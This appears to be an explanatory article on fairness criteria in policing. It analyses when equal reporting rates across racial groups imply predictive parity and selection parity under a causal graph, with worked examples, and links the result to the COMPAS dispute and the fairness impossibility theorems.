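# When equal reporting rates across groups imply predictive parity and equal selection rates

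## The claim, the causal graph and the four rates it compares

Reporting parity, predictive parity and selection parity are conditions from algorithmic fairness, the study of whether decision procedures, automated or human, treat groups of people alike. Reporting parity holds when the probability that an offender is reported to the authorities is the same in every group, and the probability that an innocent person is reported is also the same in every group. Predictive parity holds when a reported person is equally likely to be an offender in every group. Selection parity holds when the same share of each group is reported, counting offenders and innocent people together.

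A reporting process can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, but in *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, Han, Miller and colleagues (2024) claim that reporting parity implies the other two if race and crime are related in the way they assume. They mainly wanted to detect racial bias in policing from records of emergency calls and police stops, and to distinguish bias among the police from bias among callers.

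They make the claim in passing in the version published at the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In one unnumbered sentence, they write that, given their causal graph, "parity in public reporting leads to other desirable definitions of fairness", and they name predictive parity and "group fairness", their term for selection parity. In the preprint, the claim is Lemma 2 in Appendix B, with formulas for both criteria and a proof. The proof is a few lines of probability, so most of the possible objections are to the graph and the definitions.

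### The causal graph

Han and colleagues start from a set of incidents that warrant police attention, some of which go unreported. Each incident concerns one person. In everyday policing, most reports come from 911 calls. At airport security, travellers in effect report themselves by turning up. A detection system, such as one that identifies gunshots from street microphones, can alert the police without a caller.

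A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows between some of them, in which no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that an arrow marks a possible direct effect, while leaving an arrow out amounts to assuming there is no direct effect. An arrow from group to report therefore leaves open whether race affects reporting at all. Han and colleagues use six variables.

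| Variable | Meaning | Observed? | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (U) | Place, economic conditions and other circumstances | Partly | none |
| Group (D) | Race of the person, majority or minority | Yes | U |
| Offence status (C) | 1 if the person committed the offence, 0 if innocent | No | U |
| Report (R) | 1 if the incident reaches the authorities | Yes | U, D, C |
| Stop (M) | 1 if the police stop the person | Yes | U, D, C, R |
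| Police action (Y) | 1 if something follows the stop, such as a warning, an arrest or force | Yes | U, D, C, M |

Six variables make fifteen pairs, and only two pairs have no arrow. Report and police action lack one because a report leads to action only by way of a stop, which is close to true by definition. The other gap, between group and offence status, is the missing link, and Han and colleagues call it the key and only assumption of their graph. In their words, "it is the context that makes someone criminal (or not), not their race". As a formula, for every context u:

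P(C = 1 | D = majority, U = u) = P(C = 1 | D = minority, U = u)

Statisticians call this independence given the context. Among people in the same circumstances, knowing someone's race does not help predict whether they committed the offence. This follows from the graph by a rule that Wang and colleagues call the local Markov property. Under this rule, once a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything it does not influence, either directly or through a chain of arrows. Context is the only direct cause of group, and no chain of arrows runs from group to offence status.

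The assumption does not imply that groups offend at the same overall rate. Suppose 30% of incidents in one neighbourhood and 10% in another involve an offender, for both groups alike. If 80% of the minority's incidents but only 20% of the majority's take place in the first neighbourhood, the overall rates are 26% and 14%, and the difference is due entirely to context. It is disputed whether context can fully explain real differences in this way.

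Group and offence status can be independent in the population but linked among the people who are reported. Both have arrows into Report, and looking only at cases where a shared effect occurred can create a link between its causes. If callers report minority members on slight suspicion and majority members only on strong evidence, the reported majority members will include a higher proportion of offenders, even though both groups offend equally often. Predictive parity therefore also requires a constraint on the callers, which reporting parity provides.

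### The rates

Suppose one group in one context accounts for 1,000 incidents, and offenders are involved in 200 of them. Callers report half of the offenders and a tenth of the innocent people.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Innocent people | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Five rates summarise the table. The first three are inputs, and the last two follow from them.

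| Rate | Definition | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | Share of people who committed the offence | P(C = 1 given D, U) | 0.2 |
| True-report rate (t) | Share of offenders with a report against them | P(R = 1 given C = 1, D, U) | 0.5 |
| False-report rate (f) | Share of innocent people with a report against them | P(R = 1 given C = 0, D, U) | 0.1 |
| Selection rate (s) | Share of everyone with a report against them | pt + (1 − p)f | 0.18 |
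| Hit rate (v) | Share of reported people who committed the offence | pt / s | 0.556 |

The true-report rate and the hit rate are easy to confuse because both have the number of reported offenders as the numerator. The true-report rate divides it by the number of offenders (100 out of 200), and the hit rate divides it by the number of reports (100 out of 180). In this example, an offender is five times as likely as an innocent person to be reported, but 44% of the reports concern innocent people because they outnumber offenders four to one.

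Each kind of parity is a statement that some of these rates are equal across groups within every context:

- Reporting parity: t is equal, and f is equal.
- Predictive parity: v is equal.
- Selection parity: s is equal.

The base rate has no parity condition of its own on this list. The missing link makes it equal across groups by assumption.

Han and colleagues describe reporting parity as a version of equalised odds, a standard criterion for classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories). For the other two criteria they cite *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018), which collects some twenty definitions of fairness and tests them on one classifier. The classifier predicted good or bad credit for applicants in a German data set, and the paper compares married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Among applicants predicted to have good credit, 73% of the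 men and 74% of the women actually had it, which Verma and Rubin considered close enough to satisfy predictive parity. Equalised odds failed because 70% of the men with bad credit were predicted to have good credit, compared with 55% of the women.

Their results also show how much the words "within every context" matter. The classifier predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. When Verma and Rubin held the loan amount, credit history, employment and age fixed, the gap reversed, with 46% for men and 49% for women. They call the first comparison group fairness or statistical parity, and the second conditional statistical parity. Han and colleagues use "group fairness" for something closer to the second, since their formula holds context fixed.

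The lemma covers only selection parity and predictive parity within each context. A reader could take the sentence in the conference paper to mean that reporting parity implies every group fairness criterion, because much of the fairness literature uses "group fairness" for all criteria that compare statistics between groups, including reporting parity and predictive parity.

The phrase "equal reporting rates" is just as easy to misread, because it might suggest that callers report the same percentage of each group, which is selection parity. Suppose a second group in the same context also has 1,000 incidents and 200 offenders, and callers report 60 of the offenders and 120 of the innocent people. The total is again 180 reports, so the selection rate is 0.18 in both groups. But t is 0.3 instead of 0.5 and f is 0.15 instead of 0.1, so reporting parity fails for both rates, and only a third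 of the reports concern offenders. These differences don't show up in the totals. Detecting them requires knowing who was guilty, and offence status is the only variable in the graph that Han and colleagues mark as unobserved.

### Intervening on perceived race

The conference version defines reporting parity by an intervention, where the table above uses ordinary conditional probabilities. For both values of c and every context u, the definition requires:

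P(R = 1 | do(D = majority), C = c, U = u) = P(R = 1 | do(D = minority), C = c, U = u)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who explains it with a barometer in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013). A low reading is a reason to expect a storm, but not if someone has forced the needle down. P(storm | reading) is the chance of a storm when the reading is observed, and P(storm | do(reading)) is the chance when the reading is forced. The question for reporting parity is therefore whether changing the race in an incident, with everything else left alone, would change the chance of a report.

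Nobody can reassign a person's race, and Han and colleagues grant that the idea of manipulating it is controversial. They instead intervene on the race the observer perceives, following Greiner and Rubin (2011), *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. For example, a caller might see a man trying the handles of parked cars. The intervention changes the race the caller perceives but not the street, the hour, the man's conduct or his guilt. Reporting parity holds if the probability of the call stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, criticise this approach but agree that it has become the widely accepted way to give "the causal effect of race" a definite meaning.

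In the main text of the paper, D is the race of the individual in the incident, but in a footnote it is the perception of that race that varies. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, treats these as separate set-ups, because an officer can encounter a Black driver on a dark road without perceiving the driver's race. Similarly, a caller can hear shouting through a wall without perceiving the race of the people involved. When callers do not perceive the recorded race, comparing recorded groups only approximately tests how callers respond to race.

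With D read as perceived race, the graph allows Han and colleagues to replace the intervention with an observation. An intervention on a variable deletes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph as it was. The only arrow into group comes from context. Pearl showed that, once the direct causes of a variable are held fixed, it makes no difference to the other variables whether its value arose naturally or by intervention. Holding context at u therefore gives

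P(R = 1, C = c | do(D = d), U = u) = P(R = 1, C = c | D = d, U = u)

and the same equality holds for C = c alone. Dividing the first equality by the second yields

P(R = 1 | do(D = d), C = c, U = u) = P(R = 1 | D = d, C = c, U = u)

which is Lemma 1 of the conference version. The right-hand side is t when c is 1 and f when c is 0, so the definition by intervention and the definition by rates pick out the same condition.

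The derivation would still hold if the graph had an arrow from group to offence status, but it requires context to contain every common cause of group and the other variables. Suppose the recorded context is a police district, residents on its north side phone the police more readily than those on the south side, and one group lives mostly in the north. Then t and f will differ between the groups even if no caller pays attention to race. The conditional probabilities would be accurate, but it would be wrong to interpret them causally.

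Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the intervention itself. They argue that how people perceive someone's race often affects, or is affected by, how they perceive other things that bear on a decision. They point to studies in which names typical of Black Americans led people to form beliefs about the bearer's income and criminal record. If callers do the same, no intervention can change the perceived race of the man by the parked cars without also changing how else the caller perceives him. Han and colleagues acknowledge the scholarship that treats racial categories as socially constructed, but say that the limits of large policing data sets kept them from adopting that approach.

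Leavitt responds to this dispute by arguing that holding everything else equal is a choice, and that effects of race are equally well defined when associated traits vary with race. His running example is a prosecutor reading arrest files. One comparison is between a Black and a white arrestee who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. In another, the white arrestee was instead arrested on the Upper East Side, where a white arrestee is more typical. The choice can decide the result. In a campaign experiment that Leavitt reanalysed, Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when associated traits varied with ethnicity, but showed no such preference when those traits were held equal. Reporting parity is an all-else-equal condition because it fixes context. It can hold in every neighbourhood even if one group attracts far more reports overall because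 it is concentrated in neighbourhoods where people call the police often.

The dispute over interventions on race does not affect the implication from reporting parity to the other two conditions. The proof in the preprint treats t and f as ordinary conditional probabilities and never uses the "do" notation, so someone who thinks that intervening on race is meaningless can still accept it. The dispute does affect whether a gap between the groups' values of t or f counts as racial bias among callers.

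## What follows from equal reporting rates, and what does not follow in reverse

Within a context, the missing link makes the base rate p equal across groups, and reporting parity makes the true-report rate t and the false-report rate f equal. The selection rate s and the hit rate v can be calculated from p, t and f using two identities, so they are also equal across groups. This proves the lemma when offence status and report are both yes-or-no variables. The same identities can be used to check which implications hold in the other direction, and the preprint of the policing paper contains a mistake about this.

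### Two identities

The selection rate adds the reported offenders, pt, to the reported innocent people, (1 − p)f. Collecting the terms in p gives

s = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

In a group without offenders, the selection rate s would equal f, because every report would be a mistake. Each percentage point of offenders raises s by t − f percentage points. In the earlier example, with p = 0.2, t = 0.5 and f = 0.1, s is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18.

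The formula for the hit rate is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. The odds v/(1 − v) are the number of reported offenders for every reported innocent person. Dividing pt by (1 − p)f gives

v/(1 − v) = pt / [(1 − p)f] = [p/(1 − p)] × (t/f)

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Before any report, the odds that a person in the example is an offender are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. A report multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 5. The odds become 5 to 4, so the hit rate is 5/9, or 0.556.

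The right-hand sides contain only p, t and f, so two groups with the same three values have the same selection rate and hit rate, whatever their size. Suppose a second group in the same context accounts for 300 incidents instead of 1,000, and 60 of them involve offenders. Callers who report half of the offenders and a tenth of the innocent people make 30 + 24 = 54 reports. The selection rate is 54/300 = 18% and the hit rate is 30/54 ≈ 0.556, both the same as for the first group.

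The preprint proves predictive parity through the odds identity, then deduces selection parity from the base rates, the reporting rates and predictive parity. The second step doesn't need predictive parity, because s depends only on p, t and f.

The odds identity divides by f, so the odds are undefined when callers never report an innocent person. The hit rate is then 1 in every group with at least one reported offender, so predictive parity still holds. If callers report nobody in some context, s is zero for every group and there is no hit rate to compare.

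Measured rates never agree exactly, so the effect of small differences in reporting also matters. A gap of one percentage point in f changes the selection rate s by at most one point. When offenders are rare, the hit rate can change much more, because it is a ratio with f in the denominator. Suppose that in both groups 1% of people are offenders and callers report half of them, but callers report 1% of innocent people in one group and 2% in the other. The selection rates are 1.5% and 2.5%, but the hit rates are 34% and 20%.

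### The general proof

The identities cover offences and reports with two values each. A more general proof works directly with independence, and it needs only two steps. Write D ⊥ C | U for "group is independent of offence status given context". The premises and the conclusion are then:

- Missing link: D ⊥ C | U
- Reporting parity: D ⊥ R | (C, U)
- Conclusion: D ⊥ (C, R) | U

In the conclusion, group is independent of offence status and report taken as a pair. To prove it, split the probability of any combination of the two:

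P(C = c, R = r | D = d, U = u) = P(C = c | D = d, U = u) × P(R = r | C = c, D = d, U = u)

This holds for any variables, by the definition of conditional probability. We can drop D = d from the first factor because of the missing link, and from the second because of reporting parity. Group then no longer appears on the right-hand side, so every combination has the same probability in every group.

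*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls this rule contraction. It is one of five properties that *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) takes from a 1979 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. If we treat those five as axioms, we can derive further facts about independence without going back to the probabilities.

In the yes-or-no case, the conclusion means that every group has the same two-by-two table of shares. In the example, reported offenders make up 10% of the group, unreported offenders 10%, reported innocent people 8% and unreported innocent people 72%. Any rate that depends only on these four shares is therefore the same in every group, including the share of offenders among unreported people, which is 100 out of 820, or 12.2%. The lemma as the preprint states it leaves out this equality because predictive parity concerns only reported people.

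*Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines seven fairness measures for classifiers, including selection parity (which it calls demographic parity), predictive parity, equal overall accuracy and "treatment equality", which compares the ratio of missed cases to false alarms across groups. All seven depend only on the four shares, so reporting parity and the missing link together imply them all. In the example, accuracy is 82% and the ratio of missed offenders to wrongly reported people is 100 to 80. *Maximal Fairness* finds that at most three of the seven can hold together, but that limit can apply only when the groups' tables differ, which is the case the fairness impossibility theorems cover.

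The proof does not require that there be only two groups, or that offences and reports take only two values. For this reason, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, treat fairness criteria as independence statements, which apply to variables of any kind, including continuous ones. Suppose that 80% of people are innocent, 15% have committed a minor offence and 5% a serious one. Callers use the emergency line to report 2% of the innocent people, 10% of the minor offenders and 60% of the serious ones. They then report 6.1% of all people on that line, and 49% of those reported are serious offenders. Both figures are the same for every group with these shares and reporting rates.

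However, the premises must hold at the level of detail at which people respond. Suppose callers report 40% of minor offenders, 90% of serious offenders and 10% of innocent people, regardless of group. Offenders make up 20% of both groups, but 80% of the offences in one group are minor, compared with half in the other. The true-report rate is then 0.5 in the first group and 0.65 in the second, and the hit rates are 0.556 and 0.619. If guilt is recorded only as yes or no, this looks like a failure of reporting parity. If offences are graded by severity, reporting parity holds, but the missing link fails because the groups differ in their mix of offences.

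The conclusion must also be conditional on context. In the two neighbourhoods described earlier, 30% and 10% of incidents involve an offender, and the first has 80% of the minority's incidents but 20% of the majority's. If t is 0.5 and f is 0.1 in both, the groups have equal selection rates and equal hit rates within each neighbourhood. Across the city, however, callers report 20.4% of the minority and 15.6% of the majority, with hit rates of 64% and 45%. A citywide comparison would find neither selection parity nor predictive parity, even though every caller treats the groups alike.

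The same conclusion follows from the causal graph if the arrow from group to report is deleted. Baer and colleagues explain the rule, known as d-separation. A path between two variables transmits no association if it passes through a common cause or an intermediate step that is held fixed, or if two arrows meet at a variable on the path and neither that variable nor anything it influences is held fixed. Without the arrow from group to report, every path from group to report or offence status either passes through context, which is held fixed, or has two arrows meeting at the stop or the police action, neither of which is held fixed.

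Reporting parity can also hold with the arrow in place, if opposite effects cancel. Baer and colleagues give a numerical example in which one variable raises another by six units along one path and lowers it by six along a second, so the two look independent. They consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone has arranged it. Effects could cancel among callers if half of them report 70% of minority offenders and the other half 30%, while all of them report 50% of majority offenders. If the two kinds of caller come across minority offenders equally often, t is 0.5 for both groups. If f is also equal, the lemma applies in full and the two groups have identical tables, although every caller treats the groups differently.

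### The six pairs of equalities

After the proof, the preprint adds the stronger claim that any two of four equalities (reporting parity, equal base rates, predictive parity and selection parity) imply the other two, except for the pair of predictive parity and selection parity. The version that Han and colleagues published in the conference proceedings omits this claim. It refers readers to an "Appendix Section A" for the proof but ends with its references. The claim is false in general. Three of the six pairs do not imply the other two equalities, and two of the remaining three do so only under conditions.

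Most of this follows from counting equations. The four shares in a group's table add up to one, so any three suitable numbers, such as p, t and f, determine the table. Reporting parity equates two of those numbers across groups, and each of the other equalities equates only one. Combining reporting parity with one of the others therefore gives three equations, which is normally enough to make the tables identical. Any two of the others give only two equations, so one number can still differ between groups.

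| Pair | Do the other two follow? | Condition, or example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting parity, equal base rates | Yes | Callers report at least someone |
| Reporting parity, predictive parity | Yes, with a condition | t and f are both above zero |
| Reporting parity, selection parity | Yes, with a condition | t differs from f |
| Equal base rates, predictive parity | No | p = 0.2; (t, f) = (0.5, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.16) |
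| Equal base rates, selection parity | No | p = 0.2; (t, f) = (0.5, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.05) |
| Predictive parity, selection parity | No | (p, t, f) = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.25, 0.133) |

### Pairs that include reporting parity

The pair in the top row is the lemma itself. For reporting parity with predictive parity, one has to work back from the hit rate to the base rate. Solving the odds identity for p gives a formula that also appears in a survey by del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*:

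p = vf / [vf + (1 − v)t]

If v, t and f agree across groups, then so does p, and selection parity follows, except when the formula reduces to 0/0. This happens whenever f is zero, because v is then 1, even if callers miss most offenders. Del Barrio and colleagues associate the exception with perfect prediction, a narrower case in which callers report every offender and no innocent people. Suppose callers report half of the offenders and no innocent people in two groups of 1,000, one with 200 offenders and the other with 400. They make 100 correct reports in the first group and 200 in the second. Reporting parity and predictive parity hold, but the base rate and selection rate are twice as high in the second group. The formula also gives 0/0 when t is zero, because all the reports then concern innocent people and v is zero whatever the base rate.

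For variables with more than two values, the corresponding rule is the intersection property. Under this property, if group is independent of report given offence status and context, and independent of offence status given report and context, then group is jointly independent of report and offence status given context. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that the property holds for strictly positive densities, which for yes-or-no variables means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. *Introduction to Machine Learning* illustrates the need for this condition with variables that are exact copies of one another. Once one copy is known, the others are constants, and a constant is independent of everything.

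Perfect reporting has the same structure, since the report then always matches offence status. The yes-or-no case needs less than positivity, though. If callers report every offender, one cell of the table is empty, yet reporting parity and predictive parity still imply the rest as long as the callers also report some innocent people.

Reporting parity with selection parity requires a different condition. Del Barrio and colleagues subtract the selection identity for one group from that for the other. With t and f equal across groups, the result is

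gap in selection rates = (gap in base rates) × (t − f)

If the selection rates are equal, the left-hand side is zero, so either the base rates are equal or t equals f. When t equals f, callers report offenders and innocent people at the same rate, so a report carries no information about guilt. Del Barrio and colleagues set this case aside because a useful predictor should have a much higher true positive rate than false positive rate.

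Airport security is an example of this case in law enforcement. Han and colleagues treat every traveller as reported, so t and f both equal 1. Reporting parity and selection parity then hold whatever the base rates are, with a selection rate of 100% in every group. The hit rate equals the base rate, so predictive parity holds only if offenders are equally common in each group.

Their scenario of advanced automated policing comes close to the other exception. They assume that almost everyone such a system reports is an offender, so f is likely to be very small. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.001, a base rate of 20% gives a hit rate of 99.2%, and a base rate of 40% gives 99.7%. Reporting parity and predictive parity together still imply exactly equal base rates, but an auditor would need to measure hit rates to within a fraction of a percentage point to use this.

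### Pairs without reporting parity

Equal base rates and predictive parity do not imply reporting parity, and the preprint overlooks this. If p is the same in both groups, the odds identity makes the hit rates equal whenever the ratio t/f is the same, and that ratio does not change if callers multiply both rates by the same factor. Suppose callers report 50% of offenders and 10% of innocent people in one group, but 80% and 16% in the other, which is 1.6 times each rate. With 1,000 incidents and 200 offenders in each group, callers make 180 reports in the first group, 100 of them correct, and 288 in the second, 160 of them correct. The hit rate is about 56% in both groups.

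| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported offenders | 100 | 160 |
| Reported innocent people | 80 | 128 |
| All reports | 180 | 288 |
| Selection rate | 0.18 | 0.288 |
| Hit rate | 0.556 | 0.556 |

Proportional over-reporting of this kind does not change the hit rate, the fraction of reports that turn out to be justified, even though an innocent member of group B is 1.6 times as likely to be reported as an innocent member of group A. With this base rate and this ratio of offender to innocent reporting rates, the selection rate could be anything up to 0.36, which it reaches when callers report every offender and a fifth of the innocent people.

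In the policing paper, Han and colleagues describe public reporting as "unbiased" when reported people of different races are equally likely to be innocent, which is predictive parity. Callers who over-report one group's innocent and guilty members by the same factor would count as unbiased in this sense, although they violate reporting parity.

Equal base rates and selection parity also don't imply equal reporting rates or predictive parity. In the table of pairs, callers report 70% of offenders and 5% of innocent people in the second group, instead of 50% and 10%. That makes 140 + 40 = 180 reports out of 1,000, and 78% of them concern offenders instead of 56%. Callers are more accurate about the second group, but the total is the same as before because they make 40 more reports of offenders and 40 fewer of innocent people.

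Selection parity puts no constraint on the hit rate here. With p = 0.2 and s = 0.18, any t from 0 to 0.9 is possible if f equals 0.225 − 0.25t. Callers report only innocent people at t = 0, only offenders at t = 0.9, and people at random at t = f = 0.18. Baer and colleagues quote a related objection by Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalised odds in 2016, that demographic parity permits a firm to accept the qualified applicants from one group and random individuals from another, provided the percentages match. Similarly, callers in a neighbourhood could know one group well enough to identify offenders and make indiscriminate calls about the other.

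The exception that the preprint does recognise, predictive parity with selection parity, fails because base rates can differ. If s and v are the same in both groups, reported offenders make up the same share of each group, so pt must be equal. Del Barrio and colleagues express this as a ratio, with true positive rates inversely proportional to base rates. If 40% of the second group are offenders instead of 20%, callers must report 25% of its offenders instead of 50%, and 13.3% of its innocent people instead of 10%, to keep s and v equal. In both groups, 180 of the 1,000 incidents then lead to a report, and 100 of those reports concern an offender.

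The two groups differ only among the unreported, where 100 of 820 people are offenders in the first group and 300 of 820 in the second. With these selection and hit rates, the second group's base rate could be anywhere from 10% to 92%. Nobody could narrow that range from the reports alone, even if they knew exactly who among the reported was guilty.

A stricter version of predictive parity would close this gap by also requiring w, the share of offenders among unreported people, to be equal across groups. Del Barrio and colleagues use this version when they state that selection parity and predictive parity cannot both hold if group and outcome are dependent. They note that both can hold under the ordinary version in the yes-or-no case.

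Under the strict version, predictive parity and selection parity fix s, v and w, and therefore the whole table. Equal base rates and predictive parity also suffice when v ≠ w, because p = sv + (1 − s)w can then be solved for s. The only pair that still fails outright is equal base rates with selection parity, which is listed as valid in the preprint, so the preprint's list of exceptions is wrong on either reading.

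Although neither predictive parity nor selection parity implies reporting parity when base rates are equal, the two together do. For any base rate strictly between 0 and 1, the definitions of the rates can be rearranged into

t = sv/p and f = s(1 − v)/(1 − p)

so groups that agree on p, s and v must also agree on t and f. Given the missing link, reporting parity is therefore equivalent to predictive parity and selection parity combined. It also follows that a gap between the groups in either the selection rate or the hit rate, within a single context, is enough to rule out reporting parity. Equality in only one of the two rates is not enough to establish it.

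## How the result fits with the fairness impossibility theorems

When base rates are equal, a reporting process can satisfy reporting parity, predictive parity and selection parity at once. This is consistent with two well-known theorems about algorithmic risk scores, according to which an imperfect score cannot have both equal error rates and equal hit rates in two groups with different base rates. Han and colleagues mention this conflict only in passing, remarking that notions of fairness "can often be incompatible". The missing link makes base rates equal within each context, so the theorems don't apply there. Pooling the contexts can make the base rates differ again, and the theorems then apply to the groups as a whole.

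### COMPAS and the identity behind the dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups. ProPublica compared false positive rates, which correspond to the false-report rate f, while Northpointe compared hit rates.

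*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings hold in the same data, ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County (3,696 Black and 2,454 white). COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and anyone above a chosen cutoff counts as high risk. The two groups had about equal hit rates at every cutoff of 4 or more. Their error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs, including 7, which some critics of ProPublica preferred to its choice of 4.

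The explanation is an identity. In the notation used here, it is

f = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × t

Chouldechova's formula is the odds identity for the hit rate, solved for f, with t written as 1 − FNR. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label. If two groups have the same v but different p, the ratio f/t must differ between them, so they cannot have both the same t and the same f.

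In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The odds of reoffending are 1.04 and 0.64, so at any cutoff with equal hit rates, f/t is 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. Suppose both groups have a hit rate of 60% and the score flags 60% of reoffenders in each. The false positive rate is then 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. In the real data, the score also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which widens the gap in false positive rates.

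Chouldechova also worked out how such a gap affects penalties if courts punish high-risk defendants more harshly. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in f. If a high-risk label adds ten months, and f is 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve 1.6 months more on average than white defendants.

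A score with equal error rates would instead have unequal hit rates. With t and f the same in both groups, the ratio of the groups' hit-rate odds equals the ratio of their base-rate odds, which is again 1.63. If 60% of white defendants rated high-risk reoffended, 71% of Black defendants rated high-risk would.

### Scores with many levels

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result, for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. They require three things of a score:

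- Calibration within groups: among the members of either group with a score of 0.3, 30% belong to the positive class (they reoffend, for example), and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who belong to it have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not belong to it also have the same average score in both groups.

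By their theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

Reports fit this framework if we treat a report as a score with two levels. Each person's score is the share of offenders among people with the same reporting status. In the earlier example, with p = 0.2, t = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the score is 0.556 for reported people and 0.122 for unreported people. The average score is 0.339 for offenders and 0.165 for innocent people.

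The proof starts from the fact that, in a calibrated score, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members in the positive class. The average score therefore equals the base rate. If x is the average for innocent people and y the average for offenders, then

(1 − p)x + py = p

Each base rate p gives a straight line of possible pairs (x, y). For p = 0.2 the line is y = 1 − 4x, and the pair (0.165, 0.339) lies on it. For p = 0.4 the line is y = 1 − 1.5x. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, and the two lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1. At that point every innocent person scores 0 and every offender scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide, and every point on them satisfies the balance conditions.

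Calibration is stricter than predictive parity because it also covers unreported people. In the earlier example, callers report half of the offenders and nobody innocent, so reporting parity and predictive parity hold despite base rates of 20% and 40%. But 11% of unreported people are offenders in the first group and 25% in the second, so no single score for "not reported" is calibrated in both. When base rates differ, the conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues can all hold only if prediction is perfect.

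Their second theorem covers scores that meet the conditions only approximately. If every equality holds to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most g(ε), or offenders have an average score of at least 1 − g(ε) in both groups, where

g(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For ε = 0.0001, g is 0.01, so the base rates must be within one percentage point of each other unless prediction is nearly perfect. For ε = 0.01, g is about 0.105. The theorem therefore does not exclude a ten-point gap in base rates when the fairness conditions hold to within 1%. Near-fairness does require something close to one of the exceptions, but the bound is loose at the tolerances an auditor would use.

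For yes-or-no reports, the odds relation gives each group's hit rate exactly. If t = 0.5 and f = 0.1 in both groups, and the base rates are 20% and 21%, the hit rates are 55.6% and 57.1%. A small difference in base rates therefore causes a small failure of predictive parity. In this example, the gap in hit rates is about one and a half times the gap in base rates.

### Equal base rates within a context

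Within a context, the lemma is the equal-base-rate exception to the impossibility theorems. The missing link gives both groups the same base rate p, so Chouldechova's identity allows them to have the same v, t and f. She notes that all her criteria can also be assessed with some covariates held fixed, as the lemma does with context.

Equal base rates make the fairness conditions compatible, but do not ensure that any particular score meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns the base rate to everyone, which meets all three conditions but is useless. They also show that, even with equal base rates, deciding whether an informative fair score exists is NP-complete if a rule must give the same score to everyone with the same features, and so is probably intractable for large problems. Han and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming reporting parity, and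 the lemma then applies however informative the reports are.

### Pooling the contexts

Kleinberg and colleagues make an assumption that closely resembles the missing link. In their model, people with the same features are equally likely to belong to the positive class regardless of group, and the groups differ only in how common each set of features is. If we read "features" as "context", the equal likelihood is the missing link, and Han and colleagues also allow groups to be distributed differently over contexts.

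The scoring rule in their model uses only a person's features, so it treats offenders and innocent people with the same features alike. Among people with the same features, t therefore equals f, and both are the same for the two groups. The lemma's premises and conclusion all hold for each set of features, whereas the impossibility theorem compares whole groups made up of the same people.

The assumption does not restrict Kleinberg and colleagues' result. They point out that features can be so detailed that members of different groups never share them, in which case the assumption holds trivially. Han and colleagues cannot define contexts this finely, because if no context contained both groups, there would be nobody to compare and equality "within every context" would require nothing.

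The earlier example of two neighbourhoods showed that rates can agree within each context and differ overall. A second example shows how this brings the conflict back. For both groups, offenders make up 10% of incidents in the first context and 40% in the second. Callers report half of the offenders and a tenth of the innocent people, whatever the context or group. The majority has 800 incidents in the first context and 200 in the second, and the minority has 500 in each. For both groups, the selection rate is 14% and the hit rate 36% in the first context, and 26% and 77% in the second. The first two columns of figures below pool the contexts. The other two show the results if callers in the second context report a fifth of innocent people instead of a tenth, again regardless of group.

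| | Majority, f = 0.1 in both | Minority, f = 0.1 in both | Majority, f = 0.2 in second | Minority, f = 0.2 in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 160 | 250 | 160 | 250 |
| Reported offenders | 80 | 125 | 80 | 125 |
| Reported innocent people | 84 | 75 | 96 | 105 |
| True-report rate | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| False-report rate | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.140 |
| Selection rate | 0.164 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.230 |
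| Hit rate | 0.488 | 0.625 | 0.455 | 0.543 |

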